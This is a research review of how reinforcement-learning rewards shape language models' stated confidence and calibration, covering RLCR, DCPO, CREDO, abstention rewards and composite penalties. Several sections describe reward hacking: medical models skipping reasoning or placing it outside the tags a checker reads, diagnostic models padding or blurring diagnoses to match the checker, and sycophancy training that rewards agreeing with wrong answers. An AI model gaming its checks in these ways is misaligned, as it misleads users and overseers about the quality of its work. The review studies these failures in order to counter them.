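Some rewards depend on how confident a response sounds. Before checkable rewards became popular, developers relied mainly on learned reward models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models give a response a higher score just for stating high confidence. They made two copies of a response, added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other, and had a reward model score both.

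For responses that the benchmark marked as the better of two, ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, scored the high-confidence copy higher in 2,884 cases and the low-confidence copy higher in 89. For the worse responses, where low confidence would often have been more appropriate, it still favored the high-confidence copy by 2,598 to 374. A second model, trained directly on preferences, showed the same tendency by smaller margins, 1,780 to 1,205 for the better responses and 1,755 to 1,222 for the worse ones.

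Leng and colleagues also compared two pairs of released models before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, the models' stated confidences spread over a wider range before this training and clustered near the top of the scale after it. The reward model's bias may explain the shift, but the prompts in their baseline, a standard PPO run, did not ask for a confidence score. In that run, the bias could have acted only through confident wording in ordinary responses, which the experiment with added scores did not test.

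*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested a reward that directly favored confident wording. The experiment trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 750 steps to be sycophantic, meaning to agree with a user's mistakes. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, and 0.2 for hedging. Words expressing certainty added up to 0.5. Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the untrained model, 0.099 for a control model with supervised training on trivia, and 0.103 for the sycophantic model. The sycophantic model's ECE did not differ significantly from that of the untrained model (p = 0.38) or the control (p = 0.41).

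The training may have been too weak to change the model much. In a check before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and during training a penalty kept it close to its starting point. The measurement could also have missed an effect. Sahoo read confidence from the probabilities of the options A to D before the model wrote anything, whereas the bonus depended on words in a written reply. A model could learn to sound certain without changing those probabilities. The margin of error on each ECE was about 0.025, so a rise of a few hundredths could also have gone undetected.

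Sahoo then corrected all three models' probabilities with a formula fitted to 200 other questions. The sycophantic model's ECE fell to 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the control. Sahoo interprets this difference as miscalibration that the correction could not remove. But the untrained model's ECE was 0.060 after the same correction, so the remaining error is not evidence that the reward damaged calibration.

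### Training on the model's own certainty or agreement

Some researchers train models without reference answers by rewarding consistent answers. In majority-vote training, a response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is the most common one in its group of sampled responses. Related methods reward the model for assigning high probability to its own tokens or for making less varied predictions. These methods directly reward confidence, as measured by consistency or token probabilities.

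Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer can work well at first, because that answer is right more often than its other answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) applied this majority-vote training to the test questions themselves. Average accuracy on three mathematics sets rose from 23.0% to 45.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 25.5% to 35.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the Qwen gain may come from finishing responses properly, since Wang, Yang and colleagues greatly improved the same model with a format reward alone.

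Yu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question and found that very common answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were unreliable. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges the advantages of rewarded responses when they are rare and so gives weak majorities extra influence.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using several rewards based on the model's own outputs. Accuracy often improved early and then dropped sharply. After ten passes through the data, majority-vote training ended with accuracy near zero because the model gave the same final answer to whole batches of different questions. Its responses then agreed almost completely, so by a consistency measure the model was highly confident, though it was nearly always wrong. Training on the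 model's own certainty ended with the model confidently repeating itself. A reward based on reference answers did not cause a collapse.

Stopping training early avoids the worst of this. At its best checkpoint, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% over nine benchmarks with majority voting, up from 29.5% before training and close to the 43.9% it reached with reference answers. But choosing that checkpoint required a validation set with known answers, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

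Ye and colleagues traced the collapse of majority-vote training to the tokens of the final answer. During training, the probabilities of those tokens diverged from the original model's much faster than those of the reasoning tokens. Raising the probability of a popular answer is the most direct way to increase agreement, and it doesn't require better reasoning. Training remained stable when they stopped the reward from updating the answer tokens, or gave those tokens a quarter of the usual update. With half the usual update, accuracy declined slowly, and with three quarters it collapsed quickly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, avoided the early collapse but still got worse late in training.

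A milder form of the problem can occur even when average accuracy barely changes. Ye and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by majority vote on test questions. On AIME 2024, its accuracy per attempt was 6.9% before training and 6.7% after, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 23.3% to 6.7%. After training, it solved two of the 30 problems on every attempt and never solved the other 28.

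### Why the results differ

Starting confidence accounts for much of the disagreement among the experiments with correctness rewards. In the decision tasks, the Qwen3 models began at 97% to 99%, so their confidence could rise very little. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence rose from 93% or less to near 100%, and the token-based confidence that Ma and colleagues measured rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. Confidence ended close to the maximum in all these cases, and whether the gap between confidence and accuracy widened depended on how much accuracy improved. In the sycophancy experiment, average confidence was at most about 65% both before and after training, so it could have risen much more, but that experiment did not reward correct answers and measured confidence before any reasoning.

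The kind of confidence measured matters as much as the training. After a chain of reasoning, almost any model will give its answer token a probability close to 1, so this probability can reveal little about what training changed. Stated confidence depends on the prompt, as the reversal in Damani and colleagues' results shows. The training algorithm seems to matter less here. Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation pushes forecasts toward extremes, but models were highly overconfident both in the decision-task experiments, which used this division, and in Damani and colleagues' runs, which did not.

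The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, except for the 14-billion-parameter model in the majority-vote study. Yaldiz and colleagues found no consistent trend in calibration across the three model sizes they tested. The training runs were also short: Yaldiz and colleagues used 500 examples per task, Ma and colleagues trained for about 120 steps, and Damani and colleagues made one pass over 15,000 to 20,000 questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and none of these experiments tracked a model's stated confidence through a run that long in which only correctness was rewarded.

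## Trials of rewards for calibrated confidence

Rewards that depend on stated confidence can remove most of a model's overconfidence on questions like those it trained on. The improvement is usually smaller on unfamiliar tasks, and researchers disagree about how much these rewards reduce accuracy.

### The RLCR procedure

RLCR, which rewards correctness and subtracts a Brier penalty, has the model write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1, in that order. Each part goes in its own pair of tags, and the model gets a format reward for including all of them in the right order. The HotpotQA prompt includes instructions to raise specific doubts, such as an ambiguity in the question or another approach that could lead to a different answer, and not to suggest corrections.

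Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions they had altered to create uncertainty. The original questions come with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. Each altered question has eight paragraphs. A third of the altered questions keep both necessary paragraphs, a third keep one, and a third keep neither. The main test questions all included both.

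The researchers also trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. They kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors by the answer checker can make training unstable. The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training in both cases. "Classifier" means a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers are right.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
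|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | Correctness + classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| | Correctness + classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
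| | Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would score 0.235, so most of the improvement comes from lowering average confidence to match accuracy, and a smaller part comes from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

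The separate classifier did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, and it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on mathematics. It was weaker on other tasks, and it requires running a second large model. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better because the model reasons about its uncertainty, can use the internal representations that produced the answer, and has to keep adapting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training.

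The reward matters more for calibration than the written analysis does. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis at test time, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they told the correctness-trained model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The analysis also more than doubled the average length of RLCR responses, from 113 tokens to 249. The correctness-trained model averaged 92.

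RLCR improved calibration on HotpotQA for two other models, more for OLMo-2-7B than for Qwen3-8B. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with correctness-only training, while Qwen3-8B had 0.23 and 0.36. For both models, accuracy with RLCR was within a point of accuracy with correctness-only training.

### A formatting error that looked like forgetting

On mathematics, the model's uncertainty analyses were generic and rarely mentioned specific steps in the solution. Damani and colleagues therefore tried a supervised warm-up. They took 500 of the original model's solutions, had DeepSeek-R1 write an analysis of each, and trained the model on the results before starting RLCR. The warm-up improved calibration, but accuracy on other tasks was 7.1 points lower than with RLCR alone.

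The researchers first suspected that the model had forgotten skills it did not need for mathematics. When they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put a seemingly random number in the answer tags. After they added an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there for questions unrelated to mathematics, accuracy on other tasks rose from 43.8% to 49.8%, which recovered most of the loss. The main problem was how the model formatted its answers, which a scoring program that reads only the tags would have recorded as a large loss of ability.

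### The argument that accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward such as RLCR's has a more basic flaw. They prove that, when a model is overconfident, training updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

For the single question used in the proof, let A be the model's average accuracy and C the average confidence of its responses. Let Cov be the covariance between a response's correctness and its confidence, which is positive when correct responses tend to be more confident. The calibration loss ℓ measures the mismatch between C and A.

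Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and states 95% confidence when right and 85% when wrong. Its average confidence is then 91%, far above its accuracy. One way to lower that average is to make the 95% responses rarer, but those are the right ones. Ma and colleagues express this through the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when a small step toward one goal is a step away from the other:

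inner product = −(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov.

If the model is overconfident, raising its confidence increases the loss, so ∂ℓ/∂C is positive. If Cov is also positive, the inner product is negative.

The calculation leaves something out. It treats A as a fixed target, although training for accuracy raises A and so narrows the gap from the other side. If the loss is the squared gap (C − A)², including this effect gives

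inner product = 2(C − A) × (A(1 − A) − Cov).

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so Cov cannot exceed A(1 − A), and the whole expression is positive for an overconfident model. In the example, A(1 − A) is 0.24 and Cov is 0.024. A small step that raises accuracy by one point therefore raises average confidence by a tenth of a point, and the gap shrinks. With this loss, the conflict exists only if the target stays fixed while accuracy improves.

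RLCR penalizes each response according to that response's own outcome, so the target varies with the outcome. In the example, a right response with 95% confidence loses 0.0025 and a wrong one with 85% confidence loses 0.7225, so the penalty favors right answers even before the reward for correctness is added. The penalty can favor wrong answers in an underconfident model. If every response states 20% confidence, a right one loses 0.64 and a wrong one loses 0.04, but the reward of 1 for correctness outweighs that difference.

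The proof and the RLCR theorem are therefore compatible. The theorem identifies which answer and confidence earn the most reward on average, while the proof describes a single training step with a different loss. Two goals can also conflict at one point in training and still share the same best outcome. Neither result settles whether RLCR learns more slowly in practice, but there are reasons to think it might. A correct solution earns 0.99 if it states 90% confidence but only 0.51 if it states 30%. Because RLCR gives every token in a response the same advantage, this difference affects the reasoning tokens as well as the stated number.

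### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), aims to remove this interference by having the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The advantage of the tokens before the marker depends only on correctness, while that of the confidence tokens depends on how close the stated number is to a target. The separation is incomplete because both parts still update the same weights.

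The target is the blend of individual and group accuracy mentioned earlier, weighted equally. If six of the eight responses in a group are right, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy than a 0 or 1 based on the individual response alone.

The reward depends on the absolute distance from this target, so the model still has some incentive to overstate its confidence. If it cannot tell its right responses from its wrong ones in this group, it gets the highest average reward by stating 87.5%, the more common target, although only 75% of the responses are right.

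Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and averaged the results over five test sets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, group accuracy as the only target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, own outcome as the only target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

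DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR and about equally well calibrated. The last row is the most direct evidence for separating the rewards, since accuracy fell by 3.5 points and ECE doubled when the rewards were not separated. The results were similar for Qwen3-14B, where DCPO averaged 64.5% accuracy and RLCR 59.8%, with an ECE of about 0.14 for both.

RLCR's loss in accuracy depends on the prompt given to the model it is compared with. The correctness-trained Qwen3-8B scored 57.4% when it had to state its confidence and 60.4% when it did not. RLCR scored only 0.9 points below the lower figure. But the correctness-trained model, unlike the RLCR and DCPO models, had not practiced stating its confidence during training.

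Damani and colleagues had tried a similar separation by training their correctness-trained model further with a calibration reward that affected only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point, perhaps because its outputs had become less varied. DCPO trains both parts together from the start, which may be why it did better.

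### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Three other groups have compared RLCR with correctness-only training. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and on programming, with three random seeds for each. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics. Wang and colleagues, whose work on starting confidence was discussed earlier, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table shows accuracy on tests similar to the training data.

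| Study | Model and training data | Correctness only | RLCR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | −0.9 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | −2.4 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | 58.1% | 55.3% | −2.8 |
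| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | +1.2 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled), mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |

RLCR typically lowers accuracy by zero to three points. The Llama model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, lost much more, and nobody has explained why.

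The losses are concentrated on hard questions. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, RLCR scored below correctness-only training on AIME 2024 (32.8% against 40.0%) and AIME 2025 (24.1% against 28.3%) when both models stated their confidence. It scored higher on all three easier sets. Fan and colleagues found losses of 4.6 and 6.9 points on the same two competitions and less than two points on each of their other five mathematics sets.

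The RLCR formula predicts this pattern. A small improvement on a hard question adds much less reward under RLCR than under a binary reward, but the same improvement adds almost twice as much when the answer's chance of being right is already near 90%. Each AIME set is small, though, and the loss on AIME 2026 in Fan and colleagues' experiment was just one point.

The training set-up may also contribute. Damani and colleagues, who found the smallest losses, sampled 32 responses per question and removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Fan and colleagues sampled eight, and their description of the training includes the division. But Wang and colleagues also describe the division and found no loss, so the division can't be the whole explanation.

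DCPO's results only partly hold up. Fan and colleagues found it 4 points more accurate than RLCR on mathematics and 2.3 points more accurate on programming, but worse calibrated on both, with an ECE of 0.217 against RLCR's 0.159 on mathematics and 0.153 against 0.075 on programming. Wang and colleagues found DCPO slightly less accurate than RLCR, with a slightly better ECE. Separating the rewards seems to protect accuracy in some set-ups, but it does not reliably improve calibration.

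### Reading confidence from reserved tokens

Newer methods change where the confidence comes from or how training acts on it. Fan and colleagues object to having the model write its confidence as a number, because sampling makes the number noisy and models in practice use only a few values. On mathematics, RLCR's stated confidences gave 15 possible cutoffs for deciding which answers to trust.

Their method, CREDO (short for "confidence readout"), adds two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its answer and analyzed its uncertainty, its confidence is

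P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)),

where P is the probability the model gives each token at that point. This number varies continuously and gave 372 possible cutoffs on mathematics. Because the program calculates the confidence and doesn't sample it, training can adjust the weights directly to reduce the squared distance from a target. A reward only tells the model how well a sampled number scored.

CREDO uses the same blended target as DCPO but scores the stated confidence by its squared distance from that target. This removes DCPO's incentive to exaggerate, because the best single confidence level for a group with six right answers out of eight is the average target, 75%.

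CREDO also uses confidence to improve accuracy. It gives more weight to answers whose outcomes differ most from the model's confidence within the group, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes. When Fan and colleagues removed this weighting, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% on mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% on programming. Each ablation used one seed.

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from combining the reserved tokens with direct training. The combination gave an ECE of 0.094 on mathematics, compared with 0.262 when the tokens were trained only through a reward and 0.251 when direct training was applied to ordinary digits. Fan and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, a small additional predictor trained on top of a correctness-trained model. It came close on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.106, but its 0.125 on programming was well above CREDO's 0.052.

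CREDO's main practical drawback is that the confidence doesn't appear as a number in the text, so an application needs access to the model's token probabilities to calculate it.

### Confidence from the response or the reasoning

C2GSPG, by Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), also measures confidence without having the model write a number, using the probabilities of the response's tokens instead. It then adjusts the policy gradient, the rule for updating the model, according to that confidence. When Ma and colleagues reran it on Qwen3-8B, AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.749 for token-based confidence after ordinary GRPO. ECE improved only from 0.248 to 0.230, and accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.6%. The method therefore mainly improved how well confidence ranked the answers, and confidence levels still differed widely from accuracy.

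RL-ARC asks the model for two numbers, its confidence in the answer, a, and its confidence in the reasoning, r. Lee and Lee start with the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty:

- λ₁(a − r)² if the answer is right, which discourages confidence in an answer that exceeds confidence in the reasoning behind it;
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong, which discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error.

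The reward has no independent check on whether the reasoning is sound, so r can learn only from whether the answer was right. The second penalty can also push confidence below its honest level. If the model gives the same number for both, its best choice for an answer with probability p of being right is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 + λ₂)).

With λ₂ = 0.5, an answer with a 60% chance of being right should have a confidence of 50%. If a model is overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, generally lowering its confidence in this way would reduce ECE without making the model any better at recognizing its errors.

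The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. On other tasks, RL-ARC lowered ECE from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16, while AUROC stayed at 0.54. With only the penalty on wrong answers, ECE was 0.15, and with only the penalty on right answers, it was 0.21. Lower confidence is not the only effect, however, because Qwen3-8B got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.66 on other tasks and 0.83 instead of 0.76 on mathematics.

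### Changing the model's habits before training

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to models' tendency to state only a few high confidence values. When responses are sampled in groups of eight, a value that the model uses 1% of the time appears in about one group in 13, so training can seldom reward it. The researchers also prove that the strength of training's push toward or away from a value is at most the value's current probability multiplied by the range of expected rewards. A model that almost always states 95% is therefore slow to shift to 40%, even when 40% would be better.

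RLCR did not correct this tendency in their experiment. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning:

1. The original model writes 50 responses to each question.
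2. A program replaces the stated confidence in each response with the average of the response's outcome and the question's success rate.
3. The researchers choose equal numbers of responses for each confidence value, because 61% of the values would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to reproduce the confidence in every response, but learns the reasoning and answers only from correct ones.

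Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT, a warm-up before reinforcement learning, with five confidence rewards. It lowered ECE and raised AUROC with all five, on both mathematics and other tasks. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on other tasks, whereas Damani and colleagues had seen accuracy fall with their warm-up. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT reduced overconfidence but lowered AUROC on other tasks from 0.657 to 0.612.

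The next table compares these methods with RLCR in the same study. Each pair of numbers gives the RLCR result first.

| Method | Model and training data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 68.2% → 75.2% | 0.159 → 0.103 | 0.228 → 0.138 |
| CREDO | Qwen3-8B, programming | 55.3% → 60.0% | 0.075 → 0.064 | 0.170 → 0.117 |
| RL-ARC | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 54.8% → 56.5% | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.20 → 0.16 |
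| RL-ARC | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.0% → 66.1% | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.17 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 |

Gains cannot be compared across studies because the test sets and prompts differ. "Other tasks" means programming in the first row, mathematics in the second, and mostly factual or general reasoning questions in the rest. Each method's developers ran the comparison themselves, and RLCR may have received less tuning.

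### What the trained confidence measures

RLCR models vary their stated confidence instead of always reporting their average accuracy. On HotpotQA, the stated values covered the whole range, and answers given with higher confidence were right more often. The confidence also depends on the particular solution. When Damani and colleagues sampled 16 analyses of a fixed answer, the confidences were usually close together, but they varied more when the model solved the question afresh each time.

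Yax and colleagues (2026) find that trained confidence tracks accuracy near the training data, but elsewhere tracks the consistency of the model's answers. Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy when the model's errors vary, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, confidence based on consistency would be high even though the answer is wrong.

A test by Damani and colleagues suggests that confidence on unfamiliar tasks does not simply reflect how often each answer appears. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be at most 1, as it would be if confidence equaled the frequency of each answer. For the RLCR model, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other tasks. The model was sometimes highly confident in different answers to the same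 question.

### Confident errors, unfamiliar tasks and model size

For a user who relies only on confident answers, the error rate among those answers matters more than ECE. Fan and colleagues measured this error rate in the half of the answers with the highest confidence. On mathematics, 7.3% of these were wrong after correctness-only training, 4.8% after RLCR and 1.4% after CREDO. On programming, the figures were 20.3%, 19.1% and 11.5%. RLCR reduced ECE on programming from 0.182 to 0.075 but left almost as many errors among the most confident answers.

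Calibration usually gets worse when the task changes, as it did for Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model. For Wang and colleagues' RLCR model, ECE was 0.145 on mathematics and 0.312 on general questions. Both models were still much better calibrated on the unfamiliar tasks than models trained only for correctness, so part of what they learned carries over. A developer who measures calibration only on the training task will overestimate how far users can trust the model's stated confidence on other tasks.

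The benefit may also depend on model size. In single runs on mathematics, Fan and colleagues found that RLCR reduced ECE from 0.391 to 0.145 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 0.221 to 0.186 for one with 4 billion, and from 0.174 to 0.167 for one with 8 billion. The correctness-trained models became more accurate with size, which by itself lowers the ECE of an overconfident model and leaves less miscalibration to correct. With CREDO, ECE stayed between 0.094 and 0.116 at all three sizes. The largest model in these trials has 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether confidence rewards would help much larger models.

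## Trials of format penalties, abstention rewards and other added terms

Developers have tried to stop reward hacking by penalizing known exploits, by rewarding the model for saying it doesn't know, and by limiting how training changes the model. These remedies often reduced the behavior they targeted, but several left the original exploit in place or led to a new one.

### Two exploits in medical questions

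*Med-RLVR* (2025) describes training a three-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions. On health questions from another benchmark, this model scored 8 points higher than one trained with supervised fine-tuning. The Med-RLVR model had to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Its responses were at first short and disorganized, then well formatted but wordy, then concise. It then began to exploit the reward in two ways.

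In one exploit, the model put an answer inside the reasoning tags without any reasoning. For a patient with itchy, watery eyes, such a response contains only the statement that ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment, followed by the answer letter. In the other exploit, the model reasoned step by step before the opening tag, against its instructions. The answer can still be correct in both cases, but a doctor who wants to check the reasoning finds none in the first, and a program that reads only the tagged text misses it in the second.

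### A composite reward for medical answers

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, designed a reward to prevent both exploits:

R = 1.0 × R(binary) − 0.5 × P(answer) − 0.3 × P(structure).

- R(binary) is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in a wrong format. The formula gives no value for a right answer in a wrong format.
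- P(answer) penalizes answers given without reasoning. A program converts the text inside the reasoning tags into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its similarity to phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, it becomes the penalty.
- P(structure) is a fixed penalty for writing more than a set number of words before the opening reasoning tag.

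A right answer without reasoning still earns at least 0.5 if it breaks no other rule, because the similarity cannot exceed 1. Even a mild penalty can work, since skipping the reasoning earned no extra reward without the penalty. With the penalty, the model benefits from skipping the reasoning only if the reward from higher accuracy outweighs the penalty.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two small models on 1,000 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and tested them on 200 MedQA questions and 200 health questions from the broader MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each cell shows accuracy, then the share of responses that broke the format rules, both in percent.

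| Model | Training | MedQA | MMLU-Pro health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41 / 3 | 18 / 30 |
| | Without the penalties | 41 / 11 | 20 / 32 |
| | With the penalties | 42 / 6 | 15 / 36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 10 / 60 | 12 / 57 |
| | Without the penalties | 34 / 23 | 19 / 45 |
| | With the penalties | 40 / 5 | 19 / 20 |

The penalties clearly reduced violations for Qwen. Llama's drop from 11% to 6% amounts to ten responses, which could be chance, and its violations on the unfamiliar questions rose slightly. The sample is also too small to show whether the penalties affected accuracy.

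A separate breakdown suggests that nearly all of the improvement came from the structural penalty. Without the composite reward, 13% of responses had too much text before the tag, and at most 1% gave the answer away early. With it, the rates were 2% and zero. Early answers were so rare to begin with that the experiment barely tested the penalty for them.

The violation rates also come from the same surface checks as the penalties, so a model that learned to evade the penalties would appear to have stopped hacking. In a more independent check, people made 150 comparisons and preferred the penalized Llama model's responses more than five times as often as the untrained model's. Because the comparison was with an untrained model, the preference may reflect other effects of training.

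A penalty can instead depend on an answer's meaning. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case or gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. To catch vague diagnoses, the checker penalizes a diagnosis if it matches most of the closely related but wrong diagnoses recorded in the original case.

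### Rewarding "I don't know"

To discourage guessing, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the abstention rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%. GRPO applies the same threshold within each group of responses. The group's mean reward is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so abstaining has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones.

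Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The models received retrieved documents in some tests and answered from memory in others. The table gives average percentages over the four sets. The abstention rates are 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
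| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | (Before training) | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | Binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | Three-level | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | (Before training) | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | Three-level | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention, as expected from its incentive to guess. Compared with the binary reward, the three-level reward lowered the Llama model's rate of wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points and its rate of right answers by 7.8 points. About a fifth of the additional abstentions therefore replaced right answers, and for Qwen the share was about 15%. Both shares are well below 50%, the threshold under which this reward favors abstaining, so on average the models did not abstain too often by that standard. A user who can easily check answers might still prefer the guesses.

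After training, the model abstained on only 2.7% of questions in GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set, and got 84.6% right, up from 83.0% before training. R-Tuning, a supervised method that teaches the model to say "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer, led it to abstain on 91.3%.

Models abstain more often when the reward for abstaining is higher. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, answering becomes worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. On CRAG, the abstention rates were 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%, and the error rates were 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the highest score, but their score is right answers minus wrong ones, so it also counts each abstention as 0. If each abstention counted as half a point, the reward of 0.5 would score highest.

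The three-level reward can also fail if the answer checker is poor. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model as the checker. When they replaced it with a rule-based program, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got almost none right. False negatives can explain this, because a right answer that the checker rejects earns −1. If the checker rejects at least half of all right answers, the average reward for answering is never higher than the reward for abstaining. Under a binary reward, the same errors would give the model no reason to abstain.

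### What a sum of rewards conceals

When a developer adds several rewards together before GRPO compares the responses, different results can produce the same advantages. *GDPO* (2026) illustrates this with two responses and two rewards worth 1 each. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases, so earning both rewards counts no more than earning one.

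*GDPO* proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding the results. The second response then gets +1 for earning one reward and +2 for earning both. (The paper gives 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) A final step rescales the advantages across the batch of questions so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, adding rewards before normalizing them discards information about the trade-offs between them, while normalizing them separately preserves more of it.

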